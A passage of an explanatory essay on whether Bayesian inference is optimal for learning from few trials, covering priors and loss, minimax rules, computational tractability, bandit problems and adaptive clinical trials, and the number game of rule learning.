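# Bayesian Inference as Optimal Learning from Few Trials, and Whether Priors Make It Tractable

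## Bayes' rule, priors and what "optimal" means

In Bayesian inference, a learner gives a probability to each possible explanation of what it observes and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives, using a fixed formula called Bayes' rule. The formula dates from the eighteenth century and the work of Thomas Bayes and then Pierre-Simon Laplace, who applied it across the sciences. Most twentieth-century statisticians preferred frequentist methods, which treat the unknown quantity as fixed and judge a procedure by its performance over many imagined repetitions. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, credit the later revival of Bayesian methods largely to better algorithms, above all Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling techniques that made the calculations feasible for complicated models.

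Advocates often call Bayesian inference the optimal way to learn from few trials. A short theorem supports this claim, but it holds only relative to choices made before the first observation.

### Bayes' rule on a coin

A Bayesian learner needs a hypothesis space, which is the set of explanations it considers at all, and a prior, which is the probability it gives to each of them before seeing the data. When data x arrive, each hypothesis h has a likelihood: the probability that h gives to exactly those data. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the data:

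P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / P(x)

The denominator P(x) is the sum of P(x | h) × P(h) over every hypothesis in the space. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a box holds nine fair coins and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it three times and gets three heads. The prior for drawing the two-headed coin is 0.1, and the likelihood of three heads with that coin is 1, so their product is 0.1. The prior for drawing a fair coin is 0.9, and the likelihood of three heads is 1/8, so their product is 0.1125. The posterior for the two-headed coin is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1125), or about 0.47. A single tail would reduce it to zero permanently. This hypothesis space doesn't include a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Such a coin has a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero, so no number of tosses could lead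 the learner to it.

More often the chance of heads, θ, could be anything between 0 and 1, and the prior is a curve over that range. The Beta family suits coins well. Beta(a, b) has height proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every chance of heads is equally plausible. Beta(20,20) is a hump around one half, with roughly 95 percent of its weight between 0.35 and 0.65. It might describe the beliefs of someone who has just taken an ordinary coin from a purse. The likelihood of some number of heads and tails is θ^heads × (1−θ)^tails, so multiplying it by the prior only adds to the exponents. The posterior is Beta(a + heads, b + tails), and the probability of heads on the next toss is (a + heads) / (a + b + tosses).

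| Basis of the prediction | Before any toss | After 3 heads in 3 tosses | After 300 heads in 400 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) prior | 0.50 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 301/402 = 0.749 |
| Beta(20,20) prior | 0.50 | 23/43 = 0.53 | 320/440 = 0.727 |
| Share of heads so far | – | 1.00 | 0.750 |

Two learners with different priors disagree widely after seeing the same three tosses but nearly agree after four hundred. Sosa and colleagues show that the prediction is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the observed share of heads, where the prior's weight is (a + b) / (a + b + tosses). Between three tosses and four hundred, that weight falls from 40 percent to 0.5 percent for the flat prior and from 93 percent to 9 percent for the humped one. The prior therefore matters most when trials are few, which is also when people recommend Bayesian inference most strongly.

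With enough data, and under standard regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best-fitting value for any prior that is continuous and above zero near the true value. Sosa and colleagues add that this convergence helps with estimates and intervals but does not in general extend to hypothesis testing, where the prior still affects the result.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

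Comparing ways of learning requires a loss, a number that measures how bad an action is if a given hypothesis is true. For an estimate of θ, a common choice is the squared error, (estimate − θ)². A decision rule assigns an action to every possible data set, and its risk is its expected loss when a particular hypothesis is true. Risk alone rarely settles which rule to use, because a rule may have low risk under one hypothesis and high risk under another, and the learner does not know which is true.

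The Bayesian answer is to average the risk over the hypotheses, with the prior as the weights. Statisticians call this average the Bayes risk, and a rule that makes it as small as possible is Bayes-optimal. Finding such a rule looks like a huge task, since it means comparing complete plans for all possible data. The proof that it is simpler takes a few lines, and both Kasy (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, and course notes from the University of Washington build on it. Write δ(x) for the action that a rule prescribes after data x, and L for the loss. Then

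Bayes risk = Σₕ P(h) Σₓ P(x | h) L(h, δ(x))

By Bayes' rule, P(h) × P(x | h) equals P(x) × P(h | x). Substituting this and changing the order of the sums gives

Bayes risk = Σₓ P(x) [ Σₕ P(h | x) L(h, δ(x)) ]

The expression in square brackets is the expected loss under the posterior. For a given x, it depends on the action the rule prescribes for x, but not on the actions prescribed for other data. Since the weights P(x) are never negative, a learner that picks the action with the lowest posterior expected loss for whatever data it has also minimises the average loss over all the data it might have had. If the hypotheses form a continuous range, integrals replace the sums and the argument is the same.

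Under squared error the best estimate is the posterior mean, so the Bayesian entries in the table above are Bayes-optimal estimates of θ as well as predictions. Under absolute error, the distance between estimate and truth, the best estimate is the posterior median. For the learner with the flat prior who has seen three heads in three tosses, changing only the loss moves the best estimate from 0.80 to 0.84.

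A change of prior has a larger effect. Lund University's *Minimax Estimation*, a set of lecture notes, gives the risk of the estimate from any Beta(a, b) prior after n tosses under squared error:

[ nθ(1−θ) + (a(1−θ) − bθ)² ] / (a + b + n)²

The first term in the brackets comes from the luck of the tosses and the second from the pull of the prior. For three tosses the formula gives these values:

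| Estimate based on | Risk if θ = 0.5 | Risk if θ = 0.75 | Risk if θ = 0.95 | Worst case over all θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) prior | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Beta(20,20) prior | 0.0004 | 0.054 | 0.175 | 0.216 |
| Share of heads | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.083 |

No row is best in every column. Averaged over the flat prior, the risk is 0.033 for the learner who holds that prior and 0.072 for the learner who holds Beta(20,20). Averaged over Beta(20,20), the risk is 0.030 for the flat-prior learner and 0.006 for the Beta(20,20) learner. Each learner is Bayes-optimal under its own prior but does clearly worse than the other learner under the other prior, and the theorem doesn't determine which prior to average over.

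The likelihood is also a choice. The calculation assumes that the tosses are independent and that θ stays the same throughout. If the coin wears or the tosser cheats, no hypothesis in the space is true, and the model is misspecified. In a comment on his blog post *Advantages and Disadvantages of Bayesian Learning*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford says that acting on the posterior is optimal for every loss if the prior is correct, meaning that the system producing the data really is a draw from that prior. This is a strong condition, and a learner with three observations cannot check it.

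A cautious person may prefer to choose the rule with the lowest worst-case risk instead of averaging over a prior. This is the minimax criterion. The University of Washington notes compare it with the Bayesian criterion using the example of a late riser whose class starts in seven minutes. Walking takes nine minutes, so it always makes the late riser two minutes late. The bus takes three, six, nine or twelve minutes depending on traffic, which makes the passenger zero, zero, two or five minutes late. A glance at the street gives an unreliable hint about the traffic. The minimax rule is to walk every time. With equal prior probabilities for the four traffic levels, the Bayes-optimal rule is to take the bus when the street looks clear and walk when it looks busy. Averaged over that prior, the expected delay is 1.45 minutes under the Bayes-optimal rule and 2 minutes under the minimax rule, but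 in the heaviest traffic the Bayes-optimal rule's expected delay rises to 2.6 minutes. If the prior probability of the heaviest traffic were above about 0.61, with the rest shared equally, the Bayes-optimal rule would also be to walk every time.

For the coin, the minimax estimate under squared error is (heads + √n/2) / (n + √n), as Lund University derives. After three heads in three tosses, it is 0.82. With three tosses its risk is 0.0335 whatever the coin's bias, so guarding against the worst case barely raises the average risk over the flat prior, which is 0.0333 at best. The formula is also the Bayesian estimate under a Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior. This is an instance of the complete class theorem, by which, under certain conditions, any rule that no other rule dominates is Bayes-optimal for some prior or a limit of such rules. The prior is an odd one to hold, though, because it changes from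 Beta(0.87, 0.87) for three planned tosses to Beta(10, 10) for four hundred, and how often someone plans to toss a coin should not affect what they believe about it.

Philosophers also defend Bayesian reasoning with a separate argument, known as the coherence or Dutch book argument. They argue that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Sosa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from axioms of rational preference. Neither the argument nor the axioms determine which prior to start from.

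### Saving data and saving computation

A prior may reduce the number of observations a learner needs, the amount of computation, or both. People who praise priors often conflate these two benefits, but knowing more in advance does not necessarily make the computation easier.

How many observations a prior saves depends on how close it is to the truth. A Beta(20,20) prior acts like forty earlier tosses, twenty of them heads. If the coin is exactly fair, three tosses and this prior give an estimate as accurate, on average, as the raw share of heads after 616 tosses. But if the coin lands heads 95 percent of the time, a learner with this prior needs about 105 tosses to match the accuracy of the raw share after three.

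Updating a Beta prior takes only two additions because the prior and likelihood have matching algebraic forms; statisticians call such a prior conjugate. The amount of information in the prior doesn't matter, since Beta(1,1), which contains almost none, takes the same two additions as Beta(20,20). Without a conjugate prior, the learner has to compute the denominator of Bayes' rule some other way, and that denominator is a sum over the whole hypothesis space. If a hypothesis is a list of thirty yes-or-no facts, the sum has more than a billion terms. With three hundred facts, it has more terms than the observable universe has atoms. Langford gives the example of a person who could somehow state an accurate prior over every air molecule in a room, but for whom computing the posterior might still be extremely difficult. He also suspects that many Bayesians state a convenient prior instead of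 the one they actually hold, and concedes that this often works.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not it can quickly find one. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, illustrates the difference in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. Nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

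An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of NP. No such method exists unless P equals NP, and whether it does is still an open question as of December 2026. Fortnow believes they differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

NP-hardness is a limited diagnosis because it concerns the worst cases in a whole family of problems. As Fortnow points out, software can work well on the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP. NP-hardness also doesn't imply that a problem needs exponential time. Many researchers used to assume that 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each, did need it. This assumption was called the exponential time hypothesis, and OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any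 exponential but faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the result brings nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman. The result also changes nothing in practice. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store.

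Learning from less data may not reduce the computation required. A well-chosen yes-or-no observation can halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so about T such observations can single out one hypothesis among 2^T. A computer that checks the hypotheses one at a time still needs 2^T steps. *Computational Complexity of Data-Driven Configuration for Integer Programming, Clustering, and Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which the number of training examples needed grows only in proportion to T, but finding the candidate that fits them best can be NP-hard even on a small data set.

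*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a learning problem in which, if P ≠ NP, no method can avoid the search when examples are few. Each hypothesis is a function that belongs to one logical formula. An input consists of a formula and a position number. If the formula is the function's own, the function returns the digit at that position in a coded copy of the formula's solution; otherwise it returns 0. A single informative example identifies the formula, which determines every other answer, but the learner has to solve the formula to work those answers out. With a number of examples proportional to n, the number of variables, the learner can read most of the coded solution from the data and no longer has to solve the formula. Blanc and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, any method that uses only a number of examples proportional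 to the logarithm of n must take longer than polynomial time. They also give a sharper version, but it assumed a form of the exponential time hypothesis and is no longer supported.

The hypothesis space in this construction acts as a very strong prior. It rules out nearly every function in advance, so a handful of examples is enough to learn from, but the calculation stays as hard as before. More data makes the calculation easy. The construction is artificial, and it shows only that a prior can reduce the data needed without reducing the computation, not how often this happens. Computing a posterior in a network of causes is also NP-hard in general, yet doctors reason about causes every day, so the interesting question is what makes particular problems manageable.

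### Three questions for eight cases

Eight cases, from a medical trial with few patients to human perception, test the claim of optimality. For each, we can ask which prior, likelihood and loss "optimal" is relative to, and how much worse a learner does if one of them is wrong. Showing that a method is Bayes-optimal means little if nobody has reason to hold its prior, and a method without that guarantee may do nearly as well as a Bayes-optimal one.

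Where the calculation was feasible, the prior may have made it so, through its algebraic form or by reducing the number of hypotheses. The reason may instead be some structure in the problem itself, an approximation that gives up the exact posterior, or a long computation done beforehand.

Some preference among hypotheses is unavoidable, as the no-free-lunch results in learning theory make precise, but somebody still has to choose the particular prior. In the coin example, somebody had to pick the numbers 20 and 20, just as somebody had to pick squared error, and three tosses are too few to tell whether the prior was any better founded than the goal. The prior may therefore be as arbitrary as the goal, even though it looks more like a matter of knowledge than of taste.

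## Choosing between two treatments with few patients

A doctor has two treatments for a rare disease and expects to see only a few more patients. Each patient either recovers or doesn't, and the doctor learns the outcome before the next patient arrives. The treatment with the worse record may look worse only because few people have received it, so giving everyone the other one may be a mistake. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines with unknown payouts has the same difficulty.

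In a bandit problem, such as choosing between two treatments, the learner's beliefs affect which observations it gets, unlike in the coin example. Observations can also involve harm, since a patient who receives the worse treatment may not recover. Each choice brings a reward and informs later choices, which makes this the purest case of learning from few trials.

William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, posed this problem in 1933. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) recounts a later joke by the mathematician Peter Whittle: Allied analysts had spent so much energy on the problem during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

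### Two patients, worked backwards

Suppose an old treatment succeeds with known probability c. A new treatment succeeds with unknown probability θ, and the doctor's prior for θ is the flat Beta(1,1). There are two patients, and the doctor wants to maximize the expected number of recoveries.

Backward induction solves the problem by starting with the last decision. No later patient can benefit from what the doctor learns by treating the second patient, so that patient should get the treatment with the higher probability of success. If the first patient took the new treatment and recovered, the posterior for θ is Beta(2,1), with mean 2/3. If the first patient took it and didn't recover, the posterior is Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3.

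Take a value of c between 1/2 and 2/3. A doctor who tries the new treatment first will use it again after a success and go back to the old one after a failure. The expected number of recoveries is

0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × c = 0.5 + 1/3 + c/2

A doctor who starts with the old treatment learns nothing, because c is already known, and so uses it for the second patient too, with an expected 2c recoveries. Trying the new treatment first is better whenever c is below 5/9, or about 0.556, even though the new treatment has only a 0.5 chance of helping the first patient. If c is 0.54, for example, trying the new treatment first lowers the first patient's chance of recovery by 0.04 but raises the second patient's by 0.063 on average.

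The same calculation for other numbers of patients gives these break-even points:

| Patients left to treat | Highest c at which the new treatment should go first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.616 |

The amount by which the break-even point exceeds 0.5 is the value of exploration, expressed as a success rate. As the number of patients grows, the break-even point approaches 1, because even a small chance that the new treatment is better than an excellent old one can justify a few early failures.

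Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, works through an example with four patients and two treatments whose unknown success rates have independent flat priors. The best strategy cures 5/9 of the patients on average, while any allocation that ignores the outcomes cures half. Suppose the first patient recovers on treatment 1 and the second, also on treatment 1, doesn't. Both treatments now have an expected success rate of 1/2, but treatment 2 is the only optimal choice for the third patient, because trying it for the first time gives more useful information for choosing the fourth patient's treatment. With 100 patients, the best strategy has an average success rate of 0.649. A doctor who knew from the start which treatment was better would average 2/3, so the best strategy achieves about 90 percent of the possible improvement over random allocation.

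### How large the exact solution gets

For longer trials, a computer repeats the two-patient reasoning for every state of belief the doctor could reach. Let V be the highest expected number of future recoveries from a given state, and let mᵢ be the current mean for treatment i. Then

V(now) = maxᵢ { mᵢ × [1 + V(after a success on i)] + (1 − mᵢ) × V(after a failure on i) }

V is zero when no patients remain, so the computer calculates V for the last states first and works backwards. The resulting strategy minimises the Bayes risk, where each failure counts as a loss of 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent, extends this ideal to all computable environments.

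Only the number of successes and failures on each treatment matters, not the order in which they occurred. With K treatments and at most N patients, these 2K counts and the number of patients still to come add up to N. The number of possible states is therefore C(N + 2K, 2K), the number of ways to choose 2K items from N + 2K.

| Treatments | Belief states with 100 patients |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 million |
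| 3 | 1.7 billion |
| 10 | 3 × 10²² |

With two treatments and N patients, the number of states grows roughly as N⁴/24. This is polynomial, so Berry's description of bandit problems as NP-hard is too strong for such a trial. The difficulty comes from adding treatments, because the exponent is 2K for K treatments.

Researchers have often overestimated the difficulty of the two-treatment problem as well. Williamson, Jacko and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases*, put the practical limit at 200 patients. Three years later, Jacko's software computed the complete strategy for 300 patients in 1.6 seconds on an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. The same machine could store the strategy for 1,440 patients, and in a few days it could find the best first decision for 4,440. A few counts are enough to summarize the results so far because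 the likelihood treats patients' outcomes as independent once the success rates are fixed. The flat prior contributes little to making the computation feasible.

### The Gittins index

The full table is too large to compute for ten treatments, but under certain conditions it isn't needed, because the problem splits into K separate ones. John Gittins and David Jones showed this in 1974, when many mathematicians had already given up on an exact solution. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) retell a story about an eminent researcher who, when told that someone had solved the bandit problem, replied that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved.

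The method compares each uncertain treatment with an imaginary one whose success rate is known. The Gittins index of a treatment is the known success rate at which the doctor would be indifferent between using the imaginary treatment throughout and starting with the uncertain one, with the freedom to switch later. The break-even points in the table above are indices of this kind for short trials. Gittins's theorem concerns an endless series of patients in which each patient counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. This is called geometric discounting, and it also describes a trial that continues after each patient with probability γ. The index is then

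G = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted successes) / (expected discounted number of patients treated)

*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* gives an equivalent formal definition of the index as the solution to a stopping problem with one arm, or option. If γ is 0.9, an untried treatment with a flat prior has an index of about 0.70, so it is worth trying ahead of an established treatment that cures 69 percent of patients. The best strategy for any number of treatments is to give each patient the treatment with the highest current index.

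Using an index greatly reduces the computation, because each treatment's index depends only on its own successes and failures. There are 5,151 combinations of these counts for up to 100 patients, and ten treatments with the same prior can share one table of index values.

A proof by Richard Weber shows why the split works. In it, the doctor pays a fee for each use of a treatment. The fee starts at the treatment's index, which is the highest fee at which using it is worthwhile. Whenever bad results would make the doctor abandon a treatment, its owner lowers the fee just enough to keep it worthwhile. The doctor can never make an expected profit, so the expected successes from any strategy are at most the expected fees. Each treatment's fees only go down as the doctor uses it, so a doctor who always chooses the highest index pays the largest fees earliest, and with discounting this maximises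 their total. The doctor also never leaves a treatment before its fee drops, and so breaks even. The expected successes therefore equal the largest total of fees that the doctor could pay under any strategy.

The argument requires the treatments to be independent in the prior, so that a result on one does not change the fees of another. The doctor must also use only one treatment at a time, and the unused treatments must not change in the meantime. Under geometric discounting, a pause reduces all of a treatment's future successes and fees by the same factor, so its index stays the same.

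Scully and Terenin give an example outside medicine in which the index is better than looking one step ahead. A person pays 1 for each box they open and keeps one prize at the end. One box is already open and contains 10. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box B contains 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. If the person could open only one more box, A would be better, with an expected net result of 11 against 10.6 for B. But if they can open both, starting with B gives 11.4 and starting with A gives 11.3. The index of a box is the guaranteed prize G at which opening the box would just break even. For A, ½ × (14 − G) = 1, so G is 12. For B, ⅕ × (18 − G) = 1, so G is 13. B has the higher index, so the person should open it first.

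The split fails if treatments are correlated. Suppose an old treatment cures 60 percent of patients, and two new drugs, A and B, each cure either everyone or no one, with equal probability. A fails on the first patient, and one patient remains. If the new drugs are independent, B has a 0.5 chance of working and the doctor should use the old treatment. If the doctor knows that exactly one of the new drugs works, B is certain to work. Nobody has tried B in either case, so no index that depends only on B's record can be right in both.

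Wang (2025), in *A Minimalist Bayesian Framework for Stochastic Optimization*, considers a shop that tests different prices. Fewer customers buy at a higher price, so sales at one price give information about sales at the others. Using this knowledge should reduce the number of trials the shop needs, but it rules out separate priors for each price, and it is unclear how to choose a joint prior with a tractable posterior. Wang instead puts a prior only on which price is best. The method then scores each price by how well the data fit a demand curve under which that price would be best, using the curve that fits most closely. These scores replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so the result is not an ordinary posterior, but the shop can include its knowledge of demand.

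Assuming independence in the prior therefore makes the optimum easier to compute, and a doctor might do so for that reason even when the drugs are chemically similar. Real trials usually break the other conditions too. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-Arm Clinical Trials* lists the assumption of infinitely many patients, the need to see each outcome before treating the next patient, and the absence of randomisation. In a trial of fixed size, the value of trying a treatment falls as fewer patients remain, even while that treatment goes unused, so the index only approximates the optimum. Jacko adds that for two treatments the index is hardly simpler than the exact method, because each treatment's index depends on the number of patients left as well as on its own two counts.

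### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 paper contains a much cheaper method that needs no planning. For each new patient, a doctor who uses Thompson sampling takes these steps:

1. Draw one random success rate from each treatment's current posterior.
2. Give the patient the treatment with the highest draw.
3. Observe the outcome and update that treatment's posterior.

The doctor therefore chooses each treatment with exactly the probability that it is best, given the data so far. Uncertain treatments have wide posteriors that sometimes produce a high draw, so the doctor keeps trying them. As evidence against a treatment accumulates, high draws become rare. With Beta priors, each patient requires one draw per treatment and one addition to a count, so ten treatments take only five times as much work as two.

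Thompson sampling explores more than necessary. With two treatments and flat priors, suppose the first patient recovers on treatment A. Thompson sampling gives the second patient A with probability 2/3, whereas the exact solution always uses A again. Averaged over the first patient's possible outcomes, the second patient's chance of recovery is 0.528 with Thompson sampling, 0.583 with the exact solution and 0.5 with random allocation. Thompson sampling achieves only a third of the possible improvement over random allocation, partly because it doesn't account for how many patients are left.

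Thompson sampling's guarantees are better suited to long trials. They usually concern regret, the number of successes lost compared with giving everyone the better treatment. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that when the model is correct, the regret of Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) reports that a standard bound on regret averaged over the prior is of order √(KT) for K arms and T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. For two treatments and 100 patients, √(KT) is about 14. The exact solution has a regret of only about 1.7 successes, so a bound of that size is not very informative for a small trial.

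Jacko's comparisons show that long-run guarantees may be very misleading. He tested a family of methods called UCB, which choose the treatment with the highest success rate still plausible given the data. They also have logarithmic regret, but with standard settings they lost five to ten times as many successes as the exact solution. The exact solution is best only on average over the prior, and a simpler rule did better when the true success rates were 0.1 and 0.3.

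Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, proved that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average over the prior, as the best possible strategy. A mistake is any use of a treatment other than the best one. The result holds for any number of patients, so it covers short trials too, and it confirms a conjecture from 2014. An early version of the AI model GPT-5.6 found the proof.

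The factor of two is easy to see for a single patient. Let q be the probability that the most promising treatment is the best one. Choosing it is a mistake with probability 1 − q. Under Thompson sampling, the probability of a mistake is at most 1 − q², which equals (1 − q)(1 + q) and so is at most twice as large. It was harder to show that the factor doesn't grow over many patients, when the two strategies also yield different information. In the two-patient example, Thompson sampling makes 0.94 mistakes on average and the best strategy makes 0.83.

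The theorem has limits that matter for medicine. It counts choosing a slightly worse treatment as the same mistake as choosing a useless one. Like the Gittins theorem, it requires independent treatments. It also averages over the same prior the doctor uses.

Thompson sampling can also be used in problems where planning several steps ahead is infeasible. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Myopic Bayesian Design of Experiments via Posterior Sampling and Probabilistic Programming*, adapted it to choosing laboratory experiments. Their method samples one hypothesis from the posterior and picks the experiment that would be most useful next if that hypothesis were true. Planning five experiments ahead with 100 candidates would mean searching ten billion sequences. On their test problems, the one-step method did at least as well as specialised methods.

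### What a wrong prior costs

A wrong prior about a coin does limited damage because further tosses eventually outweigh it, but in a bandit problem, a wrong prior may prevent the learner from collecting the data that would correct it.

Suppose the old treatment cures exactly half of patients and the new one cures 90 percent, but the doctor's prior for the new one is Beta(1,9), as if only one of ten earlier patients had recovered. With ten patients to treat, the exact solution under this prior never uses the new treatment, so the doctor loses four recoveries on average and gets no sign that anything is wrong. Thompson sampling gives a patient the new treatment only if a draw from Beta(1,9) exceeds 0.5, which at first has probability (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. In a trial with 75 patients, the chance that nobody receives the new treatment is 86 percent, and the expected loss is close to 30 recoveries.

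The opposite error, too much optimism about the new treatment, loses fewer recoveries. Suppose the prior is Beta(9,1) but the treatment cures only 10 percent of patients. The doctor tries it and sees mostly failures, and the posterior mean typically falls below 0.5 after about ten patients. By then around four recoveries have been lost, although a doctor who values exploration would continue a little longer. Optimism about an untried option tends to be corrected because it leads the doctor to try it, while pessimism may keep the doctor from ever gathering the evidence that would correct it.

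Two recent papers support this. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), the usual guarantees for a fixed but unknown truth assume diffuse priors, which ensure enough exploration. If the prior gives the best option too low a probability of being best, the average regret per round may never shrink to zero in the worst case. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) finds that, when rewards depend linearly on several unknown numbers, a more diffuse prior adds a one-off amount of regret from initial exploration but leaves the growing part of the regret bound essentially unchanged. This result assumes that the truth is drawn from the prior, so it measures the regret added by knowing less, not by having a wrong prior.

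*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) shows that the boundary between a harmless and a harmful error can be sharp. Its simulations use a UCB algorithm, which is not Bayesian but uses old data much as a Bayesian uses a prior. The best arm has a true mean of 0.6 and the second-best has 0.5, with 500 old observations of each. The algorithm allows for some difference between the old and new conditions. If the old data plus this allowance put the best arm between 0.5 and its true value, regret remains logarithmic and is lower than without the old data. If they put it at 0.5 or less, the algorithm chooses the second-best arm almost every time, and regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. The damage was smaller when the old data came from an algorithm that avoided arms with poor results, because the data then included few misleading observations of the best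 arm.

Outside data can help correct a bad prior. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) simulates Thompson sampling with priors worth five observations each, and suggests that an algorithm with a bad prior recovers faster when it shares data with one whose prior is better. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* mentions another remedy, which is to learn the prior from a series of similar problems. Neither is available to a doctor running one small trial of a new drug. That doctor can choose a prior vague enough that both treatments get a fair test, but this loses part of the advantage of an informative prior.

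### Recoveries in the trial or evidence for later patients

Even with an agreed prior, people may disagree about what a trial should achieve. Williamson and colleagues simulated a trial with 75 patients, modelled on a real study of severely malnourished children in shock. One treatment succeeded half the time, and the other's success rate varied between scenarios from 10 to 90 percent. They used flat priors and ran each scenario 10,000 times. They measured both recoveries and power, the probability that a statistical test at the end detects a real difference between the treatments.

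| Design | Patients on the better treatment | Power | Largest bias in the estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | Highest | 0 |
| Exact Bayesian solution | Up to about 95% | Below 0.3 in every scenario | 0.20 |
| Constrained compromise | Up to about 85% | Close to equal randomisation | 0.014 |

The exact solution was best for the patients in the trial, but it put so few of them on the worse treatment that the final comparison was weak. The compromise assigns the favoured treatment with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and adds a heavy penalty if either treatment ends up with less than 15 percent of the patients.

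The exact solution had low power because its objective counted only those 75 patients. Berry argues that the right design depends on how many people have the disease, including those who fall ill after the trial. In the United States, coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year, while Tay–Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 newborns. When many later patients stand to benefit, the same Bayesian calculation puts more weight on exploration. The prior for the success rates does not determine which patients' recoveries should count, so someone has to decide that separately.

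Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, describe a trial in which Giles and colleagues compared a standard drug combination with two new ones in elderly people with acute myeloid leukaemia. At first each patient had an equal chance of receiving any of the three. The probabilities then shifted with the results, except that the standard combination kept a probability of 1/3 while all three remained in the trial. After 24 patients, the probability of assigning one new combination had fallen to about 7 percent, and the researchers dropped it. They stopped the trial after 34 of a planned maximum of 75 patients, when the probability of assigning the other new combination had reached 4 percent. The standard combination had succeeded in 10 of 18 patients, and the new ones in 3 of 11 and 0 of 5. These counts are so small that, with flat priors, they alone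 would still leave about an 8 percent chance that the better of the two new combinations was superior to the standard.

Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, found 65 trials since 1985 that were designed to adjust allocation probabilities in this way, 85 percent of them with Bayesian methods. Trials with results used an average of 22 percent fewer patients than planned. The adjustment may not account for all of this reduction, because most of the designs also included other planned changes, such as stopping early.

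The best-known example is I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial that Berry designed. It tested 23 experimental therapies between 2010 and 2022. Berry used a method descended from Thompson's rather than looking for the optimal strategy, because drugs entered and left the trial, outcomes arrived late, nobody knew how many future patients there would be, and the drug companies and regulators wanted randomisation. Among patients who received the drug neratinib, 37 percent had no detectable cancer left at surgery, compared with 20 percent of the control group. He estimates that the figure for neratinib would have been 27 percent if the trial had assigned it equally across tumour types, so more than half of the difference came from directing the drug to the patients it was most likely to help. In *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, Norwood,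 Yau and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version that still uses Bayesian adaptive randomisation and lets patients who respond poorly move through up to three stages of treatment.

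## Guessing a rule from a handful of examples

In the coin and treatment problems, the unknown was a success rate, and a learner with a flat prior, which treats every possibility alike, could still learn something from a few outcomes. A flat prior is nearly useless when the unknown is a rule, because a handful of examples fits an enormous number of rules. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used a puzzle called the number game to study how people cope with this.

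A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. The player sees a few accepted numbers, which the program has picked at random, and judges which other numbers it accepts. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. People usually conclude that the program accepts powers of two, and therefore accepts 32 but not 87. But about 8 × 10²⁸ sets of whole numbers from 1 to 100 are logically consistent with all four examples.

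### The size principle

Tenenbaum (1999), in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, treats the player as a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are sets of numbers. If the program draws its examples at random from a set h with |h| members, each draw has probability 1/|h|. The likelihood of n examples X is therefore

P(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise

Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among the sets that fit the examples, smaller ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage multiplies with each new example. Six numbers up to 100 are powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and fifty are even. After four examples, the likelihood of "powers of two" is about 4,800 times that of "even numbers" ((50/6)⁴). If the program accepted every even number, four random picks would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

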